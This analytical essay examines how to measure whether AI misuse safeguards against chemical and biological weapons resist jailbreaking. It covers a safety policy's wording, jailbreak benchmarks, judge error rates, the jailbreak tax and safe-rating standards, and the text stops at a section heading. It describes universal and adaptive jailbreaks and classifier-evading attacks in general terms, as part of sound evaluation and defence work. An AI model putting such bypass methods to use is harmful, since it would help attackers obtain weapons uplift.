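# Measuring whether AI misuse safeguards are hard to sustainably circumvent

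## The commitment and what its words require

Companies that offer large AI models to the public add safeguards meant to stop people from using the models for serious harm. Much of this work aims to prevent models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The first safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users have often found ways around these refusals, so developers add further layers. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes four on the web page that tracks its safety policy: controls on who gets what kind of access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing weaknesses.

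A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic planned for the classifier that checks answers to update its score as the model writes. Classifiers that run during a conversation must be fast so that they don't delay ordinary users. Others that need more computation review conversations later, and their findings can lead to a fix or a closed account.

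A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks yield only a single answer, but developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so one answer would help little. Anthropic therefore concentrated on jailbreaks that work across many questions and barely reduce the quality of the model's answers, while noting that both properties are matters of degree.

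Developers employ red teams, testers who have permission to attack a system, to find jailbreaks before criminals do. They also run bug bounties, which offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Anthropic's bounty pays more for a jailbreak that works on more questions and yields better answers.

### Where the sentence stands

The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and centres on a table with three columns: a level of capability, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The first row concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical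 or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry restrict the model's behaviour "and/or" quickly detect violations and act against them. The recommendation also calls for "a strong case that these measures are difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

Anthropic stops short of promising this, writing that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the third column. The jailbreak clause is also part of a broader demand, that a developer argue strongly that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The clause describes some of what meeting that demand "will likely require". Anthropic expects to meet the criteria continuously itself, but "cannot make guarantees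 about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

Two other provisions strengthen the commitment. The first requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to discuss in it, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the standards for the thresholds its models have crossed. The second, in an appendix on competitors, turns the recommendation into a condition for going ahead in one scenario. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument along the lines of the third column or loses its lead.

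The wording has not changed since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February, although Anthropic revised other parts of the policy four times between April and July.

### The sentence, word by word

The phrase "strong case" puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic doesn't specify a level of confidence or say who judges the case. A case can also be strong when it is made and still turn out to be wrong. If a jailbreak surfaces a month after release, the safeguard has failed, even though the case for it may have been strong at release. A measurable standard has to specify whether failing means that the safeguard was later circumvented or that the case was weak at release.

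"These measures" refers back to that "and/or", so a developer could qualify by blocking nearly everything and monitoring very little, or by letting more through but catching offenders within hours. A red team whose accounts are immune from bans therefore tests only how well the system blocks misuse.

Whether a safeguard is "difficult" to circumvent depends on who is attacking it and how difficulty is measured. The first row of the table only partly specifies the attacker. Anthropic refers to "individual users and relatively small teams" but doesn't give their budget, their skill at jailbreaking or the number of weeks they have. The person who uses a jailbreak also isn't always the person who found it. In the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered the most likely danger to be a universal jailbreak that someone else has already published and that an ordinary internet search turns up.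 A novice could copy in five minutes a jailbreak that an expert might need weeks to discover. A safeguard is therefore only as difficult to circumvent as it is to obtain a working jailbreak by the easiest route.

"Reliably" could mean that the same request succeeds on most attempts, that most of the requests an attacker needs succeed at least once, or that the answers are right in the details that matter. A jailbreak can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, it may get past every classifier but leave the model giving vague or mistaken answers, and an amateur will have trouble noticing.

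"Sustainably" is about time, and Anthropic once came close to giving a number for it. In the same report, it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in five to ten, or less, which is at most roughly 37 to 73 days a year. The effect of those days depends on how they are spread out. Repairs after each of 37 separate days would repeatedly interrupt an attacker's work, but 37 consecutive days would provide more than five weeks of unbroken help, which is within the span that Anthropic's own threat model treats as dangerous. The length of the longest stretch therefore matters as well as the total, and so does how easily an attacker can move from a repaired jailbreak to a new one.

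The two adverbs also apply together, so on the natural reading a developer meets the standard if attackers find it hard to circumvent the safeguards both reliably and sustainably. A jailbreak that works on every question for one afternoon would not breach the standard, and neither would one that works on only three questions for a year. This is reasonable if weapons work needs long guidance. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about this, because a person might extract a good plan in a short session and then carry it out without the model. It provisionally left such threats out of its primary analysis, while maintaining that the safeguards reduce them too. If leaving them out is a mistake, a standard that covers only sustained circumvention misses some of the cases that matter.

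"Circumvent via jailbreaking" covers only some of the ways to get harmful help from the model. The 2025 report lists others, including abuse of an exemption for vetted customers, a stolen access key, theft of the weights, and harmless-looking questions that add up to something harmful. Theft of the weights has its own entry in the policy's table. The rest fall under the broader demand about catastrophic harm, if the policy covers them at all. A classifier outage is a borderline case, since the model could answer harmful questions without any attack. Anthropic said it would treat such an outage as similar to a period when a universal jailbreak was available, but worse.

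The second row of the table covers models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new weapons. For these models, the measures should be strong enough that even attackers with ample money and staff "would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". This wording drops "sustainably" and replaces "difficult" with "unlikely", and Anthropic does not explain the change. Taken literally, it means that any reliable jailbreak counts as a failure, however briefly it lasts, and that the test is the chance that an attack succeeds rather than the effort it takes. A plausible reason for the change is that a competent team knows what to ask and can get a lot of help from a model in a short time. Anthropic also describes the attacker in this row, which it hardly does in the first. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programmes.

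### The wording it replaced, and the wording of others

Until February 2026 the policy contained a different test. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model with dangerous capabilities had to meet the "ASL-3 Deployment Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), under which the company's measures must "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Seven criteria followed. Anthropic had to:

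- map the threats;
- build its defences in layers;
- show by red-teaming that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously useful information;
- repair breaches promptly enough that they did not meaningfully help an adversary;
- specify beforehand what evidence would show the system to be within the accepted range of risk;
- set terms for trusted users with reduced safeguards;
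- cover copies of the model that run on other companies' platforms.

The new sentence's "reliably" corresponds to the old "consistently", and its "sustainably" to the old requirement of prompt repair. The old red-teaming criterion also compared the attacker's position with what "other available tools" would give. The new sentence drops that comparison, and the broader demand above it only partly restores it. More importantly, the promise to specify evidence in advance is gone, as is the consequence for failing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not make the required showing.

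The old text was no more numerical, though. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to fix the number of red-teaming hours, the level of access or the pass-fail criteria, because a principled threshold would depend on how good the monitoring was and how fast the company could respond. Those factors do matter, since a safeguard that is broken in a day and fixed in an hour may well be safer than one that holds for a month and then stays broken. But they justify a standard with several numbers that testers interpret together, rather than one with no numbers.

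When the company first had to apply the standard, in May 2025, it adopted what it called a "largely qualitative interpretation", which meant finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly, but argued that nobody can ground the probability of an AI-assisted attack in solid real-world statistics. This is a fair objection to deriving a threshold from expected casualties, but a weaker one to measuring the safeguards themselves. The report containing this argument also includes figures for hours of attack and days of repair.

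The policy's middle column, which sets out Anthropic's own plans, uses a different kind of standard. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it developed to guard against these weapons. A tester could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new systems, but the standard is unclear in two ways. "Initial" might mean the research versions that outsiders attacked in early trials or the smaller ones that Anthropic first put into service. Attackers also learn, so a classifier left unchanged since 2025 would be as robust as the original by definition, even though people who have had a year to study it may break it in a fraction of the time.

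Comparable clauses elsewhere use similar wording, and none specifies an attacker's budget or a number of hours. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and gives robustness to jailbreaks and timely detection of misuse as examples of what a developer might claim. In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, and a corporate governance body decides whether the case is adequate. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most legal weight of these because companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's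 AI Act. Its signatories undertake to make their mitigations sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

### Vague words or numbers

Anthropic defends its wording by pointing to the state of the science. It writes in version 3.4 that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations or mitigations will be needed, and that lists of required controls for future models have proved "overly rigid". It hopes to make the recommendations more specific over time. It also concedes that, without such detail, one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

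Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, makes the fuller argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself, not the company. He argues that AI changes fast, so a commitment that seemed wise can end up forcing the wrong action, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its letter and neglect its purpose. Jailbreak robustness is his main example of loose wording that worked, though he adds that the goal may not have been worth all the effort it received. Guarding the models meant building classifiers into production systems, keeping them cheap, handling complaints about false alarms, deciding on exemptions and getting partner platforms to comply. The teams responsible for these jobs had other priorities, but they cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership supported it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached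 its present robustness without something very like the policy.

Anthropic's experience with numerical requirements gives this some support. The first version of the policy required evaluations every three months, and the company reported finishing one round three days late, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. The first version also called for a sixfold safety buffer that the available techniques could not confidently predict.

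But the three-day lapse also shows an advantage of setting a number, since Anthropic could report the lapse because the policy contained a number to miss. Nobody could report in the same way that the safeguards had become only fairly difficult to circumvent. The central objection to the current sentence is that a developer can hardly be shown to have broken it. Karnofsky accepts as "fair as far as it goes" the worry that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but he also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities or that mitigations were on track. That pressure came from the heavy consequences of an adverse finding. Lighter consequences reduce it, but a company with a product to release will always have some reason to find its own case strong.

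Vague wording also causes disagreement within the company, and the best evidence of this again comes from Karnofsky. Some people at Anthropic thought the policy's standard for protecting model weights covered sophisticated employees with authorised access, while others thought the company was aiming for a lower standard. In version 2.2, Anthropic had to amend a footnote to clarify which insiders the standard covered.

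*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if adequate mitigations were not ready in time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the "fundamental design principle" of the new policy and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

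A company can set a goal that is more specific than an adjective without binding itself to a number, and Anthropic has already done so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February the company set a goal that, by January 1, 2027, its internal red-teaming should find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants together. It built an automated system, compared the findings with those of bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, and marked the goal complete on October 6. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal concerns the skill of the testers rather than the strength of the safeguards. Still, the goal had a baseline and a deadline, and Anthropic could have missed it.

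The arguments for flexibility apply mostly to fixing controls or thresholds years ahead, and much less to fixing what to measure. A developer could publish the same few quantities for every model and revise the pass mark as the evidence improves. Outsiders would then at least see whether the figures were rising or falling.

All of those quantities depend on an attacker class, which is a stated combination of skill, money, time and access against which a safeguard is rated. Whether the case is "strong" depends on how much testing supports each figure. If a test ends before any breach, the result is censored, meaning it shows only that a breach takes more time or money than the testers spent. The other words translate as follows.

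| Words in the policy | Quantity | What a tester would record |
|---|---|---|
| "reliably" | Attack success rate | The share of harmful requests on which a given jailbreak obtains a harmful answer |
| "difficult" | Time to breach | The working time a stated attacker needs to find a jailbreak that meets the reliability threshold |
| "difficult" | Cost to attack | The expected money a stated attacker spends to obtain such a jailbreak |
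| "sustainably" | Exposure window | The period from a jailbreak's first use until a repair takes effect |
| "sustainably" | Repeat exploitability | How cheaply an attacker can regain access after the repair |
| "significantly more likely" (the broader demand) | Uplift | How much further an attacker gets with the model than with the other tools available |

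## When a bypass counts as reliable

Time to breach, cost to attack, exposure window and repeat exploitability all depend on when a bypass succeeds, so a tester has to define success before measuring any of them. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department suspended access to it because of a jailbreak. According to the security company F5 (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify a few publicly known software flaws and, once, to produce code demonstrating an attack on one of them. Anthropic complied but argued publicly that the jailbreak was narrow and non-universal. The dispute was more about how much a narrow bypass should count than about whether one had occurred. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported,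 and users regained access the next day.

### Four definitions of success

The least demanding definition of a bypass is one harmful answer to one request. Such an answer reveals a gap in the safeguards, but the same prompt may fail on the next attempt because a model's answers vary. A stricter definition requires the jailbreak to work repeatedly on that request. A universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain. The most demanding definition requires uplift, meaning that the answers get an attacker further than the other available tools would.

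These definitions can give very different counts. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a public challenge in which red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons despite an early version of its classifiers. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, but only four people got answers to all eight. Even a universal jailbreak did not work automatically on each new question. The sixth question took red-teamers at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader that scored their answers, which a real attacker would not have.

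If building a weapon takes dozens of answers, as Anthropic's threat model assumes, it makes sense to measure how much time and money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. This measure is less suited to hacking, because an attacker may need only one working exploit. This makes the Commerce Department's reaction to a narrow hacking jailbreak easier to defend than the same reaction to a single answer about biology would have been.

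### A threshold of 75%

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each domain has 72 requests, so a jailbreak must succeed on at least 54 of them. Half of the requests are technical ones that outside experts reviewed, and the other half state a harmful aim more plainly. An answer counts as a success only if automated judges find that it helps with the request, stays on the subject and contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request.

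The researchers set the threshold high so that a few ambiguous requests could not change a verdict. They did not base it on what a weapon-builder needs. Anthropic describes the jailbreaks it fears most as working on "the majority of questions within a domain", which would allow a lower threshold. But the models stayed in the same order of estimated cost to attack when Timm and colleagues varied the threshold between 60% and 90%.

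A bigger weakness is that two quite different jailbreaks can have the same attack success rate. Suppose one jailbreak works three times in four on every request, while another always works on three quarters of the requests and never on the rest. Both score 75%. With the first, an attacker who tries each request three times will get an answer to about 98% of them. With the second, retrying doesn't help, and an attacker who needs 24 answers will be missing about six, possibly the ones that matter most. A tester has to send each request several times to tell the two jailbreaks apart. FAR.AI sent every request ten times for its baseline without jailbreaks, and counted the model as compliant if any answer passed.

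Testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much. FAR.AI had 1,500 candidates, all of them combinations of mostly public jailbreaking methods. Software assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The researchers put them through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

- a first screen of 8 requests, of which a candidate had to succeed on at least 4;
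- a second screen of 24 different requests, with a pass mark of 12;
- the full set of 72, with the pass mark of 54.

The first screen uses only eight requests and rarely rejects a reliable jailbreak. Leaving judge error aside, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the eight, while one that works on 10% has about a 1 in 200 chance. The last stage is a weaker test than its 72 requests suggest, because they include the 32 from the two screens, and a candidate that happens to do well on those 32 keeps its advantage. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 65% will also reach 54 of 72 by luck about one time in twenty, and a search through 1,500 candidates creates many chances for this to happen. Retesting the winners on fresh requests would deal with both problems.

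### How many requests are enough

Timm and colleagues also calculated how many requests an attacker would need in order to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, and arrived at 103. This number belongs to their estimate of the cost of an attack, not to the 72-request test, but the method works for any tester. It requires three choices:

- The chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true rate is only 75% should be at most 5%.
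- The test should be able to recognise a jailbreak that is better than the threshold by a margin of 10 points, which means a true rate of 85%.
- It should recognise such a jailbreak at least 80% of the time. Statisticians call this figure the power of the test.

In a sample of n requests, the observed success rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep false accepts at 5%, the pass mark must lie 1.645 standard deviations above 75%. For 80% power, it must lie 0.842 standard deviations below 85%. The two distances together have to fill the gap of 10 points:

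1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n) = 0.10

Solving for n gives ((0.712 + 0.301) / 0.10)² ≈ 102.6, which rounds up to 103 requests. The number of requests needed rises as the margin shrinks, from 21 at 20 points to 441 at 5 points.

By the same calculation, the pass mark is about 82%, or 85 successes out of 103. But Timm and colleagues use a pass mark of 78 successes in their cost formula, just above 75%. With that mark, a jailbreak whose true success rate is exactly 75% passes nearly half the time. The chance of wrongly passing a jailbreak falls to 5% only when its true success rate is about 68% or less.

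The better pass mark depends on who is testing. An attacker who plans to rely on a jailbreak for months should demand 85 to avoid a false accept. A developer arguing that its safeguards hold should worry more about dismissing a jailbreak that works, so 78 is the more cautious mark. A jailbreak with a true rate of 85% almost never falls below it. A standard therefore has to state the pass mark as well as the threshold and the sample size.

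### Judges that miss successes

The calculations so far depend on the tester being able to recognise a harmful answer. FAR.AI used an AI model as the judge and checked it against 600 answers that members of its red team had labelled by hand. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers (false positives) and missed 23.6% of the jailbroken ones (false negatives). These rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before a second, blind review of the 84 answers on which the judge and the human labeller had disagreed. Nobody reviewed the answers on which they had agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the data. The labellers mostly agreed with one another, but they were not experts in the domains.

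The judge's misses have a large effect on whether a bypass counts as reliable. If a jailbreak truly succeeds on a share p of the requests, the success rate the judge reports will average 0.764p + 0.023(1 − p). In biology, the judge missed more of the jailbroken answers (33.3%) but raised no false alarms.

| True success rate | Average score from the judge, all domains | Average score, biology |
|---|---|---|
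| 60% | 47% | 40% |
| 75% | 58% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% | 60% |
| 100% | 76% | 67% |

Because the judge misses some jailbroken answers, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology, even a perfect jailbreak would score 48 of 72 on average and would reach the required 54 only about one time in twelve, assuming the judge's misses are independent of each other. The judge's miss rate in biology was estimated from only 60 jailbroken answers, and the true rate could be anywhere between 23% and 46%. FAR.AI did find universal biological jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3, so the bar can be reached. But finding none in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11.4%.

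Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that this doesn't change how the models compare. This is reasonable for the two models they broke, because the judge missed similar shares of their jailbroken answers in the labelled sample (24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3). It is unknown whether the argument holds for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, which they didn't break, because the judge's miss rate on those models hasn't been measured. All 246 jailbroken answers in the sample came from Gemini and Grok. The sample also included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of them counted as jailbroken after the second look.

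A tester can correct for a known error rate by lowering the pass mark. With FAR.AI's overall figures, a score of 58% corresponds to a true rate of 75%. The correction is only as accurate as the sample of labels used to estimate the error rate. That sample should include successful attacks on the model under test, or on the most similar model that anyone has broken.

### One model, 702 successes or none

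In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in any domain. It wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". A study published a month earlier had counted 702 harmful completions from Fable 5. The two findings are compatible because the researchers counted different things and used different attacks.

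The June study made several kinds of automated attempt on each of 7,826 harmful requests in ten broad categories and counted the answers that AI judges considered harmful. FAR.AI instead counted jailbreaks. A candidate jailbreak that worked on only three of the first eight requests in a domain had already failed, so it could add nothing to the total even though it had produced three harmful answers.

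The attacks also differed in whether they could adapt. FAR.AI left out methods that query the model repeatedly and adjust to its replies, because it said they cost too much to run across thousands of combinations. It describes its standard as a minimum, and its result covers only fixed attacks. A panel of five AI judges later reviewed the apparent successes in the June study and confirmed 620, of which 570 came from adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for the others. An adaptive attack can produce a separate prompt for every request, so a large number of successes doesn't necessarily mean that any of the prompts is a reusable jailbreak.

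The subjects also overlapped only partly. The June categories included misinformation, fraud and harassment, which Anthropic's weapons classifiers were not meant to stop. Only six of the 620 confirmed answers fell under cybersecurity, the category that most clearly matches one of FAR.AI's domains. Finally, Fable 5 returned to the market on July 1 after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak that led to its suspension, so the safeguards may have been stronger during the July tests.

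A judge's false positives hardly matter to a test with a 75% threshold, but they inflate a raw count of harmful completions. If a model gave one harmless answer to each of 7,826 requests, a judge with FAR.AI's false-positive rate of 2.3% would flag about 180 of those answers as harmful. Harmful answers that the judge misses are a much bigger problem for the threshold test, where they can cause a universal jailbreak to be counted as a failure.

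FAR.AI's result is more relevant to what Anthropic calls "reliably", because it concerns something an attacker could reuse. But neither group tested whether an attacker who adapts to the model's replies could get dozens of related answers in one weapons domain.

### Averages across attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much a model's behaviour worsens under attack. In its October 2026 benchmark, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories. They sent every request to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The result is a number called the Resilience Gap:

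Resilience Gap = share of non-violating answers to plain requests − share of non-violating answers under attack

An answer is non-violating if it complies with the consortium's safety standard. Across all the models, the share of violating answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Unlike an attack success rate alone, the gap separates the effect of the attacks from the model's ordinary faults. But it can mislead about the level of danger. Under attack, the models gave violating answers to 17.85% of requests about indiscriminate weapons and 17.67% of requests for sexual content. The gaps, however, were 14.20 points and minus 2.64 points, because without an attack the models had refused nearly all of the weapons requests and far fewer of the requests for sexual content. The weapons baseline also rests on only seven violating answers out of 192 (3.65%).

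Three models had negative gaps, meaning they behaved better under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet choose among them. A model may have failed to understand the rewritten request, it may have refused because it recognised the form of a jailbreak, or the judge may have failed to decode the answer.

The benchmark's judge errs in the opposite direction from FAR.AI's. When checked against human labels, it passed 16.4% of violating answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as violating. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a model that never gave a violating answer would then still score 37.9%, twice the average the researchers report under attack. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than most, so a tester can't use these error rates to correct the published scores.

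The main drawback for judging reliability is that the results are averages, while an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works and will use the best one available. The most effective category of attack drew violating answers to 35.7% of requests on average, almost twice the overall figure. That is still an average over a whole category and eight models, so the category could still include a jailbreak that is nearly universal against one model. MLCommons doesn't publish results at that level of detail, partly to avoid guiding attackers.

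Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates that earlier researchers had published for the same attacks, partly because those researchers had defined success in different ways. Some had counted any answer without an explicit refusal, others had required a real attempt to help, and others had required the answer to achieve the harmful aim.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

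A jailbreak can meet all these thresholds and still yield poor advice. FAR.AI's judges checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. In 2025, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues coined the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of quality that comes with a jailbreak. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Nikolić's team found that the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90% across eight attacks on models of that time.

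Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise on newer Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and measured the tax as the share of its normal accuracy that each model lost. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks encode the request, and stronger models are better at reading the codes.

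These averages include many jailbreaks that the classifiers would have blocked. The ones that get through matter more, and the tax varied widely among them. The strongest, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5% and got past the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. Others that often evaded the classifier reduced accuracy by about a third. With only 25 requests, a result of 92% is compatible with a true rate from 75% to 98%. The evasion rate also measures only whether the classifier blocked the exchange, so a refusal by the model itself would still count as evasion.

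The jailbreak tax has not vanished. Performance fell more on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues may also have understated the loss, because they kept the best score from ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak, and an attacker without the answers can't tell which of the ten is best. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they cite this work as showing that the tax "disappears as model capabilities increase". Zhu and colleagues are still right to recommend that developers not rely on the tax in a safety case without measuring it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

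That recommendation conflicts with part of Anthropic's reasoning a year earlier. In its 2025 report, the company counted the likely loss of quality as a further reduction in risk. Part of its evidence came from the public challenge, where passing answers contained about 70% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards. Some of that shortfall arose because red-teamers moved on once they had a passing answer.

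Anthropic measured uplift directly in a small trial. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both other groups, and the group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet. The jailbreak got the model to answer virology questions, but it gave no measured uplift, so it failed by the uplift definition.

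The trial is too small to support much more than that. It had eight people in each group, which by a standard calculation is enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, about one and a half standard deviations, so it may have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. Technical problems also delayed the jailbreak group, which got an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warned against applying the result to other jailbreaks, and the model was far weaker than those of late 2026.

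The policy is ultimately about uplift, but a trial like this takes two dozen people several days for a single jailbreak. Testers can't repeat it for every candidate, so they will have to count universal jailbreaks and report the loss of quality separately. Deducting an assumed loss from the success rate would overstate the protection safeguards provide, because the strongest known attack has shown almost no loss of quality.

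## How safes and physical barriers are rated

Once a tester has decided what counts as a breach, they should next measure how long one takes. The safe industry has had standards for this for nearly a century, according to the European Security Systems Association's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), which compares more than 50 standards. Three of the standards in use today quantify resistance to break-ins differently. The American UL 687 uses minutes, the European EN 1143-1 also factors in the tools used, and the British LPS 1175 reports tools and minutes separately.

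### Minutes under UL 687

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published the 15th and current edition of its standard UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes*, in 2011 and reaffirmed it in February 2020. A UL bulletin (2009) lists ten classes, most named for the means of attack and the number of minutes the safe must resist it. TL stands for tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL also adds explosives. A TL-15 safe must resist tools for 15 minutes, and a TXTL-60X6 safe must resist all three means for 60. In the classes ending in X6, testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door. In the others they attack only the door and front face, so a TL-15 rating doesn't measure how long the back would last.

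The minutes are net working time. The clock runs only while the testers are using a tool on the safe and stops while they replace a broken drill bit, as the dealer Dean Safe explains. They may use hand tools, lock-picking tools, carbide drills, cutting wheels and power saws. Two people attack the safe, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. Safe & Vault Store, another dealer, adds that UL uses the same tools and usually the same group of engineers for each safe, which keeps the attacker roughly constant across products. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches (about 39 square centimetres) through it, as Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes.

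ESSA estimates that laboratory testers usually work several times faster than a burglar would, because they test safes regularly, study the drawings and get several tries. A TL-15 safe should therefore last well over 15 minutes in a real burglary.

ESSA's main objection to rating by time alone is that it counts a minute with a screwdriver the same as a minute with a heavy tool that might set off the alarm. Its example is UL 291, the American standard for cash-machine safes. Levels 1 and 2 both require 15 minutes, but their tool lists differ so much that ESSA considers level 2 at least four times as secure.

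### Weighing the tools

EN 1143-1 deals with this problem by assigning every tool a value. The tool values below come from the 2012 edition, which the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reprints in full. The current edition, the European Committee for Standardization's *Secure storage units* (2019), lists no changes to the 2012 scoring formula.

Each powered or hand tool has a coefficient, measured in resistance units (RU) per minute, which reflects the noise, smoke and other effects that could give a burglar away. It also has a basic value, a fixed number of units for the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. Accessories such as drill bits have only a basic value. The score for an attack is:

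V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

Here Σt is the total time in minutes that tools were in use, c is the highest coefficient among those tools, and ΣBV is the sum of all their basic values. Suppose the testers break through the wall of a safe in six minutes with an electric hammer (coefficient 10, basic value 25) and one chisel bit (basic value 4):

V = (6 × 10) + (25 + 4) = 89 RU

CEN calls a hole partial access when a test block, such as a cylinder 125 mm across, fits through it. Grade III requires at least 80 RU for partial access and grade IV requires 120, so the result supports grade III. If the hole had taken only five minutes, the score would have been 79 and the safe would have dropped to grade II. Complete access means an open door or a larger hole, 350 mm across if it is round. Grade III requires 120 RU for complete access, which means the safe must resist the same tools for more than nine minutes.

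Because the formula applies the highest coefficient to the whole attack time, even one brief use of a louder tool can raise the score considerably. A tool with a coefficient of 15 would add 30 units to the six-minute attack, plus its own basic value. The testers have to choose the attack they expect to score lowest, which is often not the fastest. Twelve minutes with a hand tool that has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 5 would score only 65. If that attack worked on the same safe, it would reduce the grade to II despite taking twice as long as the hammer attack.

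The drawback is that nobody can convert the score back into minutes. A score of 80 could mean just over five minutes with the hammer or 15 minutes with the hand tool. ESSA considers this kind of rating the closest to reality. But it concedes that customers need it explained, that the tool values are subjective, and that these values need rechecking every few years as risks change. CEN also acknowledges that the results depend on the testing team's skill.

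### Separate ratings for tools and delay

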